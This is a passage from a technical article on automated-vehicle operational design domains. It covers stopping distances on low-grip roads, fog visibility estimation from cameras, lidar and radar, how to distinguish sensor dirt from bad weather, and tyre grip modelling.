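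| Speed | Grip 0.8 | Grip 0.5 | Grip 0.1 | Braking at 0.4 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 26 m | 37 m | 150 m | 44 m |
| 100 km/h | 63 m | 93 m | 407 m | 112 m |
| 130 km/h | 101 m | 151 m | 683 m | 184 m |

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 400 metres to stop on ice, but only 63 metres on dry asphalt. If it detects an icy patch from far enough away, it can stop on the dry road before reaching it. If it detects the ice only by slipping on it, and the ice continues, it needs about 400 metres from that point. A grip sensor that works only by contact can therefore be perfectly accurate and still warn too late.

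A planned stop needs more distance than an emergency stop. At 0.4 g, the car needs 112 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and gentler braking would require more. The ten-second handover period in Regulation No. 157 would add another 278 metres. Few cameras can assess the condition of a road surface from that far away, and none can do it around a corner.

The car can shorten its stopping distance by slowing down. To stop within 63 metres on ice, it would have to travel at about 38 km/h. That speed may be sensible on a city street, but on a motorway it is a hazard to the traffic behind. Slowing down also doesn't remove the other effects of low grip, such as poor steering.

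### Replacing a limit the vehicle can't observe

When an important limit depends on something the vehicle can't observe in time, the developer can often replace it with a stricter limit based on something the vehicle can observe. "No ice" might become "no wet roads when the air temperature is 4 °C or lower". The threshold is above freezing because a road surface can be colder than the air, especially on a clear night. TM4CAD's attribute list similarly has a separate entry for cold road surfaces that could become icy if wet.

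A good replacement should exclude nearly all the situations that the original limit was meant to exclude. It will also exclude some safe ones, and these are the price. For the ice example:

remaining danger = hours with ice that the new limit permits

lost service = hours without ice that the new limit forbids

As an invented example, suppose an operator plans 400 hours of driving in a winter month and the route is icy for 10 of them. With a perfect ice detector, the vehicle could drive for the other 390 hours, or 97.5% of the planned service. If the monitor instead rules out driving whenever the road is wet and the air is at 4 °C or lower, and those conditions last 80 hours, 320 hours remain, or 80%. If those 80 hours include 9 of the 10 icy ones, the operator loses 71 ice-free hours to avoid 9 icy ones. The remaining icy hour might come from frost that forms on a road the monitor has classified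 as dry.

The operator could remove that last hour by excluding all driving at 4 °C or lower. The monitor would then need only a thermometer and wouldn't have to judge whether the road is wet. But if the air is that cold for 180 hours of the month, only 55% of the service would be left. Better detection of wet roads could therefore be worth a lot to the operator, even if it never detects ice directly.

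Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri give a similar example involving darkness in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*. They simulate a car with a lane-keeping system that drives at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres. With a single camera, the car's range is 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night, so they exclude night driving from the car's ODD. The ODD thus uses darkness as a proxy for detection range, which is hard to check on the road.

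Giving up night driving removes about half of the operator's hours, averaged over a year. Eichenseer and colleagues also test a version with lidar, which has a range of 193.4 metres at night, so the developer could pay for lidar instead. A lower speed limit at night might also work, since the camera's night range far exceeds the 46 metres required at 60 km/h.

The replacement is only reliable to the extent that darkness predicts detection range. A clock cannot detect the darkness in an unlit tunnel at noon, so an ambient light sensor would work better there. Neither instrument detects daytime fog, which can reduce the range far below 150 metres. Even 150 metres is not always enough to stop, since it is almost exactly the stopping distance from 130 km/h with grip of 0.5, and on ice the car would need 683 metres. The ODD therefore still needs separate limits for fog and for cold, wet roads.

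Developers may also choose a replacement because it is easy to measure, even when another would be more useful. Vreeswijk and colleagues consider rainfall rate "likely much less useful than visibility range", although a cheap windscreen sensor can detect rain and a limit in millimetres per hour looks precise. Two showers with the same rainfall rate can shorten a camera's range by different amounts, depending on the size of the drops and how much spray the traffic throws up. Vreeswijk and colleagues list visibility range separately for visible light and for the infrared light that lidar uses.

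## Measuring visibility, rain and snow from the vehicle

A limit on visibility is useful only if the vehicle can measure visibility in metres. For fog, there is a simple law to start from. Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so a dark car looks paler the further away it is, until it matches the fog behind it. The meteorologist Koschmieder described this loss of contrast in 1924:

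C = C₀e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast from close up, C is its contrast from distance d, and β is the extinction coefficient, which increases as the fog gets denser.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sets the limit of visibility at 5% contrast, so the visibility V is the distance at which e^(−βV) = 0.05. That gives V = ln 20/β, or about 3/β. If β is 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres, and an object 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast.

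The 5% contrast threshold is a convention. According to WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, Koschmieder proposed 2%, which would make the visibility in the same fog 130 metres. An ODD visibility limit in metres therefore needs a stated contrast threshold.

### Estimating fog density with a camera

Hautière, Bossu and colleagues (2011), in *Vers un système de détection et caractérisation par caméra de conditions météo*, describe a fog detector for roadside cameras that began as a method for a single camera on a vehicle. Negru and Nedevschi, in *Assisting Navigation in Homogenous Fog*, derive the vehicle version and make it steadier by combining successive frames. It relies on how the brightness I of the road changes with distance:

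I = Re^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)),

where R is the brightness of the road from close up and A is that of the sky. The software estimates β in four steps:

1. It finds the horizon by extending the lane markings to the point where they meet.
2. It converts each image row below the horizon into a distance, assuming that the road is flat.
3. It picks a vertical band of plain road that runs up into the sky, and takes the median brightness of each row.
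4. It finds the row where the brightness changes fastest. If that row corresponds to a distance dᵢ, then β = 2/dᵢ.

The last formula comes from setting the second derivative of brightness with respect to image row to zero. R and A drop out, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how dark the road is. The visibility is 1.5 times dᵢ. In the fog with β = 0.03, the brightness changes fastest at 67 metres.

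The estimate becomes less accurate as the fog thins, because distant stretches of road take up very few image rows. Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. With a visibility of 100 metres, the critical row is 29 pixels below the horizon. If the car pitches by about a tenth of a degree and the software places the horizon three pixels too low, it calculates a visibility of 111 metres. With a true visibility of 400 metres, the critical row is only seven pixels below the horizon, and the same error gives an estimate of about 680 metres.

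The method also needs even daylight and an unobstructed strip of road. A low sun adds stray light to the image, which reduces contrast much as fog does. Traffic hides the road. In one of Negru and Nedevschi's simulated scenes, vehicles prevented the software from finding the critical row at β = 0.03, but it found the row at β = 0.06. In the denser fog, that row shows road only 33 metres away, so fewer vehicles are likely to block it.

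A pair of cameras can measure fog without needing a clear strip of road. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, track fixed points as the car approaches them. The software measures each point's brightness at several known distances, fits the fog curve to all the points together, and updates the result every five metres the car travels. This works less well in countryside with few distinct features, or when the surrounding cars move at similar speeds, because the tracking becomes unreliable.

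Ding and colleagues had to set the camera's exposure by hand and calibrate each setting in a laboratory, because the brightness values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to the light received. A production car's camera adjusts its exposure continuously, so the developer would have to calibrate the whole range of exposures.

### Fog at night

At night, light from the car's headlamps crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back, so in the fog with β = 0.03, a surface 50 metres away returns only e^(−3), or 5%, of the light it would return in clear air. The fog also reflects headlamp light back at the camera, which covers the scene with a bright veil.

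In *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* (2015), Gallen, Cord and colleagues use this veil to measure the fog. Their software averages successive frames to blur out the lane markings and leave the veil, then compares the result with six reference images of fog of known density. It fits a curve to the six similarity scores and takes the visibility at the curve's peak as its estimate.

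Light from street lamps and oncoming headlights hides the veil, so the software looks for halos around the lights instead. The halos reveal fog but not its density, because their appearance also depends on the unknown distance to the lamp. The software detected fog correctly 99.86% of the time when averaged over one second of video, though all four test videos came from the same location. On a busy road at night, the domain monitor might therefore be able to detect fog reliably but not estimate visibility in metres.

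### Lidar and radar

Lidar light, like headlamp light, passes through the fog twice. The synthetic dataset *FogDrive* (2026) models the strength of a return from range R as proportional to e^(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient for the laser light. A vehicle can estimate α by measuring the same surface from two distances. Suppose a road sign's return is 3.3 times as strong at 40 metres as at 60, after correction for the weakening that distance causes in clear air. Then α = ln 3.3/(2 × 20), or about 0.03 per metre.

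Dense fog also reflects part of each pulse before the light reaches anything solid. When this reflection is stronger than the object's, *FogDrive* replaces the object with a point nearer the car. A monitor can therefore look for a cluster of false points close to the car, together with missing returns from further away. Neither sign is conclusive, because exhaust fumes and spray also produce false points, and a wet road can reflect the laser away from the sensor even in clear air.

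A single measurement of fog doesn't determine a single lidar range. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) uses a probability distribution to describe the visibility at which a target disappears from the data, and lists the angle at which the laser strikes the surface as a further factor to study.

An ordinary lidar reduces each pulse to one or a few distances, whereas a full-waveform lidar records how the returning light varies over time. Software may then be able to find the weak peak from a car behind the fog's broad reflection. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides a real-world benchmark and 12,000 simulated frames, with parts of the signal labelled as object, fog or noise. It is meant for recovering hidden objects, but the fog labels could also help a monitor distinguish an empty road from one hidden by fog.

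Radar is much less useful for measuring fog because fog barely affects it. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged at every fog density, on the grounds that simulating degradation would introduce an artefact rather than a real failure.

Rain weakens radar more, by very roughly 10 decibels per kilometre at 25 mm/h. For a target 100 metres away, the signal travels 200 metres and loses about 2 decibels, or 37% of its power. Trucks and motorcycles differ far more than that in how strongly they reflect radar, so the vehicle can infer little about the rain from one weak echo.

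### Measuring rain and snow

Most cars that detect rain use an optical sensor behind the windscreen. It shines infrared light into the glass at an angle that normally keeps the light inside. A drop on the outer surface lets some light escape, so less reaches the detector. The sensor therefore measures how wet a small patch of glass is.

Converting wetness into a rainfall rate requires a correction for the vehicle's speed. Raindrops fall at about 6 m/s, while a car at 100 km/h drives into them at 28 m/s. If air didn't deflect the drops, nearly four times as much water would hit a windscreen sloped at 30 degrees from the horizontal as when the car is parked. The actual increase is smaller because the airflow carries some drops over the roof. Spray from a truck can also wet the sensor when no rain is falling.

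BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020) requires an ODD to specify rainfall in millimetres per hour and to state the time and area over which the figure is averaged. One of its examples is a rain gauge's one-minute average. A moving car can't reproduce this measurement, because in a minute it may drive into and out of a shower that the gauge would record from start to finish.

A camera can detect rain or snow directly. Hautière and colleagues separate fast-moving streaks from the slowly changing background and measure their directions. Rain and snow streaks mostly point the same way, while image noise points in all directions, so a clear peak in the distribution of directions indicates precipitation. The method works for a fixed roadside camera, but it would need substantial changes for a moving car, where the background also moves and the streaks spread outwards from the direction of travel. It also doesn't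 measure the rate of rain or snowfall.

*PAS 1883* classifies snow by visibility, as judged by a person when snow alone is reducing it. Visibility is less than 500 metres in heavy snow and more than a kilometre in light snow. A monitor that enforces a ban on heavy snow therefore has to estimate visibility in snow, where the contrast law is least dependable. WMO advises more care with optical range in rain and snow than in fog, and Ding and colleagues exclude rain and snow from their method because the particles are too unevenly distributed in space and time.

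### Measuring the weather or the detection range

Even a perfect visibility reading doesn't show how far the vehicle's own software can detect things. In *Road Sign-Aided Estimation of Visibility Conditions*, Belaroussi and Gruyer relate visibility to detection distance for a road-sign detector. When the detector first finds a sign at 100 metres, they infer a visibility of 250 metres. By the contrast law, a sign at 100 metres then keeps 30% of its contrast, so the detector needs far more than the 5% used to define visibility.

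If a vehicle detector also needed 30%, it would work only up to 40 metres in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. That is less than the 46 metres that UN Regulation No. 157 requires even of slow lane-keeping systems.

Detection also depends on how developers train the software. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, added synthetic fog to images from the Waymo driving dataset. In the heaviest fog, recall (the share of actual objects that the software detected) was 0.076. Training a separate model for that density tripled recall to 0.232, but the software still missed more than three-quarters of the objects. A vehicle using separate models would also have to choose the right one for the conditions, so a poor estimate of fog density could make its perception worse.

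Labayrade and Aubert use atmospheric visibility to find the operating range of a vehicle's sensors, so that the system can adapt or alert the driver. The system can instead measure that range directly by recording how far away its software first detects each vehicle, sign or lane marking. This measurement reflects anything that reduces the range, including dirt on the lens, and is closer to what the vehicle needs to stop in time.

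A visibility limit keeps the same meaning after a software update, and an authority can check it against a weather instrument. A monitor would benefit from using both a visibility estimate and the distance at which the software actually detects cars. If the fog estimate predicts that the software should detect cars at 120 metres but it hasn't found one beyond 50, the estimate may be wrong, the camera may be faulty, or the road beyond may be empty.

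### Using landmarks to interpret an empty image

A vehicle can measure detection range directly only when there is something to detect. Hautière and colleagues estimate visibility from the distance to the furthest piece of road surface with more than 5% contrast. On plain asphalt without markings, that piece may be quite near even in clear air, so the estimate is a minimum and the true visibility could be much higher.

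A map removes some of this ambiguity by listing the signs that should be there. Belaroussi and Gruyer match each sign the camera detects with one on a digital map, then use the vehicle's position to calculate how far away the sign was when the camera first detected it. They convert this distance into a visibility estimate and combine the estimates from several signs, excluding outliers.

A missed sign is weaker evidence than a detected one. The detector's operating range is defined as the distance within which it has at least an 80% chance of finding a sign, so it may miss one in five even when the range is adequate. Suppose a monitor starts with a 1% probability that the range has become too short, and that in this case the detector would miss every sign. The probability rises to about 5% after one missed sign, 20% after two and 56% after three. If signs are 500 metres apart, a car travelling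 at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the kilometre between the first miss and the third.

This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but one truck could hide all three signs. The map may also be out of date. Signs are large and have strong contrast, so a camera may detect them at distances where it would miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

Radar can supply landmarks more often. Belaroussi and Gruyer describe earlier work by Gabb and colleagues that compares vehicles in the camera image with their distances measured by radar. If the radar detects a car at 80 metres but the camera doesn't detect it until 45, the camera's range for cars is probably close to 45 metres. This method works without a map, but only when there is traffic.

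### How accurate the estimates are

Learned estimators infer visibility from example images without fitting the contrast law, so their accuracy depends on those images' labels. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), a paper on ships, finds that synthetic datasets usually label haze with abstract scattering coefficients instead of distances in metres. It attributes the poor performance of learned methods in real maritime scenes to this labelling.

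Aviation has better reference instruments. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), an image dataset for training visibility estimators, describes airport weather stations as the current "gold standard". Some of these stations use a transmissometer, which measures how much light gets through a path of known length. *AIR-VIEW* aims to support estimates from a single image, without a clear-day photograph of the same place for comparison, which a car on an unfamiliar road would also need. But VisNet, one of the leading learned estimators it discusses, classifies distances of up to 20 kilometres, while a car needs to distinguish 80 metres from 120.

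The clearest error figures at road distances come from methods that use physical models or landmarks:

| Method | Test conditions | Reference visibility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, stereo cameras | Simulated daytime fog, 30–80 m | Set in the simulation | 9–21% in β |
| Belaroussi and Gruyer, mapped signs | Simulated fog, 100–400 m | Set in the simulation | Up to 28 m |
| Gallen and colleagues, headlamp veil | Fog chamber at night | Transmissometers | About 10 m below 50 m, 20 m below 100 m and 40 m below 200 m |

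These figures probably overstate how well the methods work. Ding and colleagues exclude one simulated town at 30 metres' visibility because tracking failed and produced no estimate, but a domain monitor has to act in that situation. Gallen and colleagues took their reference images from the same video as their test images, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with another camera or in another kind of fog. They also caution that uneven fog in the chamber made the transmissometer readings an imperfect reference.

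Testing on real roads is even harder. Ding and colleagues recorded 52 foggy road sequences but could not measure the true fog density, so they sorted the sequences into thin and thick fog by eye. Their method separated the two groups better than competing methods did, which is encouraging, but this test could not measure the method's error in metres.

Overestimating visibility can make the monitor miss an exit from the ODD, while underestimating it can trigger a false one. In Belaroussi and Gruyer's tests, the estimate was 172 metres when the true visibility was 150. If the ODD minimum were 160 metres, the monitor would not detect that the vehicle had left its ODD. When the true visibility was 100 metres, the estimate was 72, so a monitor with a minimum of 80 would wrongly report an exit.

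### Why "fog" is too coarse a label

Meteorologists commonly define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, but the French road-weather standard that Hautière and colleagues follow sets the threshold at 400 metres. Categories of fog density also differ between studies. *FogDrive* calls a visibility of about 165 metres light fog, Negru and Nedevschi call it moderate, and Gallen and colleagues reserve "light fog" for visibility above 300 metres.

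If an ODD requires at least 150 metres of visibility, a classifier using Negru and Nedevschi's fog categories could label every image correctly and still not establish whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, because their "moderate fog" covers 100 to 300 metres. The developer could raise the minimum to 300 metres to match the label, but the vehicle could then no longer drive itself when visibility is between 150 and 300 metres.

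An estimate in metres avoids this loss only if the monitor allows for error in the estimate. If the estimate of β could be up to 20% too low, a true visibility of 150 metres could be estimated as 188 metres. To guarantee the 150-metre minimum, the monitor would have to require an estimate of at least 188 metres.

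## Telling a dirty or failing sensor from bad weather

A camera that can't detect cars beyond 50 metres may be in fog, or it may have mud on its lens or moisture inside its housing. The vehicle can wash off mud, and if a camera has failed, another one with an overlapping view may be able to take over. In fog, the vehicle has to slow down or, once visibility drops below the permitted minimum, begin its fallback.

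If a monitor misclassifies mud on the lens as fog, it reports a false ODD exit, and the vehicle stops when it only needed to clean the lens. Misclassifying fog as mud is more dangerous, because the vehicle may keep driving outside its ODD while it cleans a lens that isn't dirty.

In a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2026) makes a similar distinction. The agency defines reduced visibility as circumstances "the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne matter or light sources that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that a vehicle may clear ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, and may adjust a camera's exposure when light shines into it. NHTSA wrote this definition for its investigation of Tesla's driver-support software, not as a general rule, but it is useful for domain monitors too.

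Whether a vehicle can clean a dirty sensor depends on its equipment. A camera washer can quickly remove mud from a lens. If the car has no washer, or the washer's tank is empty or its nozzle is frozen, the mud stays until somebody wipes it off.

A single score for image quality isn't enough to choose a response. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the severity of twelve kinds of image degradation and combines them into one health score. If only one kind is present, with severity s, the score is (1 − s)^k, where k is 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. Fog of severity 0.41 and a blockage of severity 0.31 both give a score of about 0.5, although they call for different responses. The monitor therefore reports the kind of degradation as well as the score.

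### Evidence that separates the causes

Thick mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) calls this static soiling, as opposed to the dynamic soiling caused by water and foam. Software can look for static soiling by finding pixels that hardly change over several seconds of driving. This doesn't work at a red light, where the whole scene may be still. Even when the car is moving, the sky and the car's own bonnet change little, so the software has to compare each part of the image with how that part normally looks.

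Fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones, whereas a thin, even film of dirt on the lens removes roughly the same share from both. The monitor can therefore tell fog from dirt by comparing how much contrast near and distant objects have lost.

Comparing sensors also helps, because fog usually affects every camera, while a splash of mud may hit only one. But cameras are not equally exposed to dirt. According to *WoodScape* (2019), which introduced a dataset of fisheye driving images, the front camera sits behind the windscreen, while the surround-view cameras are usually outside and unprotected. If the outside cameras all blur while the front camera stays sharp behind its wiper, dirty lenses are more likely than fog. Low sun can also blind only one camera, even a clean one, but unlike mud, its effect changes when the car turns.

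The speed of onset is weaker evidence. Mud can cover a lens between one frame and the next, but a car at 100 km/h can also enter a fog bank within seconds. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a method for surveillance cameras that detects a covered lens by a sudden loss of texture with only a limited change in brightness. A large change in brightness suggests that the lighting has changed instead. The method isn't guaranteed to detect small patches of dirt, which could still hide a pedestrian from a car's camera.

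The vehicle can also test for a dirty sensor by cleaning it and checking whether the image improves. Some cars spray the lens with warm water and blow it dry. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) also describes an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes droplets off, although each unit costs over 100 euros and serves only one camera. If cleaning takes three seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in that time, so it should start slowing down before the check is complete.

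| Cause | Typical effect | Sensors affected | After a wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects fade most | All cameras and lidar, barely radar | No change |
| Dried mud | A patch that stays in place | Often one | Usually clears |
| Road spray | Drops that move or merge | Several exposed sensors | Clears, then returns |
| Moisture inside a lens | Near and distant objects both blur | Often one | No change, but heating may help |
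| Ageing lidar laser | Weaker returns at every distance | One | No change |

### Detecting dirt on cameras

Much of the published work on dirty car cameras comes from the parts supplier Valeo. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 images and labelled the dirt in them by hand. They called the dirt opaque if it completely hid the scene, and transparent if it blurred or distorted the scene but left the colours recognisable. Their neural network could classify each 64 × 64 pixel tile separately, so that the car could keep using the clean parts of an image.

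The network found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59% to 71% of its detections were correct, depending on the camera. If it triggered the washer directly, the false alarms would waste water and the tank would need refilling more often. The network also often classified motion blur at high speed as transparent soiling.

Real images of dirty lenses are slow to collect and label, so *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) uses a generative network to add artificial dirt to clean images. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) reports that this technique improved detection accuracy by 18%. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) estimates how much of each tile of an image is covered by dirt.

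Valeo released 5,000 of its images. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) reports serious problems with them. The images come in sequences, usually of seven or eight frames from one scene, and the official split puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets. A network can therefore score well partly by remembering scenes. The released labels also have a semi-transparent class between transparent and opaque. Beránek and colleagues found plainly wrong labels in 685 images and inconsistent use of the transparent and semi-transparent classes in about 1,375.

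A new split keeps each sequence together. The best new network reached 94.0% accuracy on it, compared with 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*, but the two systems used different data, so these figures don't establish how much better the new one is. The new test set has 497 images, which probably represent only 60 to 70 scenes.

These classes describe how much of the view the dirt blocks, which is a poor guide to what the dirt is. Mud tends to be opaque and water transparent, but *WoodScape* notes that water often produces opaque regions too. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) therefore records the source of a degradation separately from its visible effect. The classes also don't include fog, so the network may classify fog as transparent soiling unless developers train it on foggy images from clean cameras.

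Aher's monitor covers both fog and blocked lenses. On artificially degraded images, it scored 0.891 out of 1 for recognising the kind of degradation. On real images of fog, rain and snow, it achieved a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, but this test didn't measure whether it could distinguish bad weather from dirt on a real lens. The monitor classifies each frame separately, so it can't use the fact that mud stays in the same place in the image while the car moves.

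Developers can train a classifier on real faults by creating them deliberately, as *VALISENS* (2025) does for fault types that are rare in existing recordings. An object detector's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the condition of its camera worsened. The paper proposes responses such as requesting a wash and switching to a fallback form of perception.

### Blocked lidar and radar

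A lidar can detect dirt on its cover because the cover reflects part of each laser pulse back to the sensor. Valeo (2023) describes a detector that monitors these internal reflections, locates the dirt and connects to the cleaning system. Timing helps to separate dirt from fog, since light returns from a cover 3 centimetres away in 0.2 nanoseconds and from fog 3 metres away in 20 nanoseconds. In a patent application for the supplier Continental, Terefe (2020) proposes a single lidar-based method for detecting both material on the window and bad weather.

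A detector that recognises dirt accurately may still mistake bad weather for dirt. *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet* reports over 99% accuracy across three classes: mud, leaves and no contamination. A clean lidar in fog belongs in the no-contamination class, but the reported accuracy doesn't show whether the network would put it there.

Built-in detectors may also miss a large blockage. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a paper on attacks against lidar, reproduces a table of fault codes in which a blocked window counts as a fault only if the blockage exceeds 30% of the area in three consecutive checks. The fault clears after five checks without a detection. If such a lidar had a field of view 120 degrees wide, a full-height strip of mud 35 degrees wide would cover 29% of it and trigger no fault, yet would hide an area over 30 metres across at a distance of 50 metres. Volvo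 Cars' *Lidar detection and limitations*, part of an owner's manual, warns that the car can't always identify an obstructed lidar and advises owners to inspect it regularly.

Water on the sensor affects radar more than fog in the air does, which is almost the reverse of cameras. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), a layer of water can bend the beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. Heating an icy radar could therefore make it temporarily worse as the ice melts. In tests reported in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), radar detected the fewest points on a car in heavy rain, possibly because of water on the radar's cover. It also picked up many more droplets in heavy rain than in light rain. A drop in detections of other cars is therefore better evidence of rain when many new detections also appear close to the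 radar, since an empty road could explain the drop alone.

### Faults that develop slowly

Some sensor faults look like neither fog nor dirt. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar by origin, as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or a combination. Fog and a dirty sensor window both count as environmental, so a monitor needs a finer distinction to decide whether to wash a sensor.

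Vibration can gradually misalign a sensor, a calibration fault that may not show when each sensor is checked on its own. A radar that points one degree off places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres, or half a lane, to one side of its true position. The monitor can detect this by comparing where the radar and camera locate the same objects. Fog may hide an object from the camera, but it doesn't consistently shift objects to one side. The monitor needs a third sensor or mapped landmarks to find out which of the two sensors has moved.

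A lidar's laser loses power with age, which shortens its range much as fog does. To tell the two apart, the monitor can reuse the comparison of one road sign's returns from 40 and 60 metres. Fog weakens the 60-metre return more, while an ageing laser weakens both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An even film of dirt also leaves the ratio unchanged, but washing the sensor should remove the film.

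Condensation inside a camera is harder to diagnose because washing the outside doesn't help, and it may appear on a cold, damp morning, when fog is also likely. Possenti and colleagues describe how a small crack can let moisture into a lens, where the crack and the condensation together scatter light in complicated, changing ways. Heating may clear the moisture temporarily, but it will keep coming back until somebody replaces the lens.

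Software faults can make a sensor look healthier than it is. If a camera's software crashes and keeps delivering the last good frame, a monitor that checks only image quality will detect no problem. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order to catch this. They also provide 94 software routines that add faults to recorded sensor data, which should help developers test such checks. However, they haven't calibrated the severity levels against real degraded sensors, so tests that use these routines can't establish a detection rate on the road.

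### Calculating the odds of fog or dirt

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these clues. The monitor starts with the odds of fog against dirt, and multiplies them by a ratio for each new observation E:

new odds = old odds × P(E | fog) / P(E | dirt)

The probabilities here are invented. Suppose fog and dirt are equally likely at first, and two cameras then lose contrast together. Fog causes this with probability 0.9, but dirt with probability only 0.05, because a splash rarely hits both cameras. The odds are now 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1 in favour of fog.

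The vehicle then washes both lenses, and neither image improves. The probability of this is 0.95 in fog but only 0.2 if the lenses are dirty, since dirt would remain only if the washer were empty or the mud were stuck. Multiplying the odds of fog by 0.95/0.2 raises them to about 86:1, or a 99% probability.

But a truck ahead could be throwing up spray that dirties both cameras at once. If this raises from 0.05 to 0.5 the probability that dirt would make both cameras lose contrast, their loss of contrast favours fog over dirt by only 1.8:1. The failed wash then raises the odds to about 9:1, or a 90% probability of fog. The chance that the monitor is wrong is now about 10% instead of 1%, with the same observations.

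Spray also weakens the washing test, because it can cover the lenses again before the monitor checks them. If the probability that washing fails to clear a dirty lens rises to 0.6, the odds fall to about 3:1. A second wash adds little evidence if the same spray or empty tank would spoil it too. Checking the radar or dropping back from the truck would provide more useful evidence.

If the images recover after a wash, that is strong evidence of dirt. Under the original assumptions, the probability of recovery is 0.8 with dirt and 0.05 in fog. In the spray example, recovery would change the odds from 1.8:1 for fog to about 9:1 for dirt.

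### When the weather dirties the sensor

Fog and dirt can occur together, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. Bad weather often dirties the sensor: slush thrown up by traffic sticks to cameras, and wet snow can cover a lidar faster than its heater melts it. If washing restores the image in these conditions, the lens was dirty, but the weather may still be bad. The monitor should estimate lens dirt and weather separately, and check visibility again once the lens is clean.

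How quickly a lens gets dirty again after a wash helps show whether the weather is to blame. If it stays clean for an hour, the dirt probably came from an isolated splash. If slush covers it again every 20 seconds, the road is probably wet or snowy, and those conditions may be outside the ODD.

Frequent washing also interrupts the camera and uses up water. If washing takes three seconds in every 20, the camera is unusable 15% of the time, and a tank that holds enough water for 200 washes would be empty after 67 minutes. Even if each wash clears the lens, the vehicle can't rely on the camera for the rest of a long journey, so it needs to plan a stop before the water runs out.

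## Estimating tyre grip before it is needed

Slush that keeps covering a camera suggests that the road is slippery, but doesn't show how slippery. Suppose an ODD requires an available grip of at least 0.4, which would exclude ice and much packed snow. To check this limit, the monitor has to estimate how much force the tyres could transmit, but the car's motion shows only how much they are transmitting now.

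The grip in use is the horizontal force on a tyre divided by the load N pressing it onto the road:

grip in use = √(Fₓ² + Fᵧ²) / N,

where Fₓ is the driving or braking force and Fᵧ the cornering force. Available grip, μ, is the highest value this ratio can reach. The two can be very far apart. In a simulation by Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation*, a 2.6-tonne electric car needs about 290 N of driving force to hold 100 km/h, or about 1% of its weight. It would need much the same force on dry asphalt and on ice.

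### How a tyre produces force

A tyre transmits force only if it slips slightly. Slip, σ, is the relative difference between the speed of the tread around the wheel and the speed of the car. At 2% slip, a driven wheel turns about 2% faster than it would rolling freely.

The brush model, as described in *Tire Modeling and Friction Estimation* (Svendenius, 2007), explains how slip produces force by treating the tread as a row of elastic bristles. Each bristle meets the road unbent at the front of the contact patch, then bends further as it travels towards the back, because the wheel and the road move at different speeds. While its tip sticks to the road, the bristle pulls with a force proportional to its bending. It starts to slide when this force exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the load on it. The load falls to zero at the back of the patch, where the bending is greatest, so sliding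 starts there and spreads forwards as slip increases.

If every bristle stuck, the total force would be Cσ. The stiffness C depends on the rubber and the length of the patch, and μ doesn't enter into it. With a load that varies along the patch as a parabola, the sliding share of the patch is

ψ = Cσ / (3μN).

The sticking bristles contribute Cσ(1 − ψ)² and the sliding ones μNψ²(3 − 2ψ). Adding the two gives

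F = Cσ − (Cσ)²/(3μN) + (Cσ)³/(27μ²N²).

This holds until ψ reaches 1, when the whole contact patch slides and the force is μN. The first term contains no μ, and at low slip it accounts for almost all of the force.

The table shows the formula's results for a tyre with a load of 4,000 N and a stiffness of 80,000 N. The percentages are shares of the available grip.

| Slip | Force if μ = 0.9 | Force if μ = 0.3 |
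|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 385 N (11%) | 357 N (30%) |
| 1% | 742 N (21%) | 635 N (53%) |
| 2% | 1,375 N (38%) | 994 N (83%) |
| 4.5% | 2,533 N (70%) | 1,200 N (100%) |

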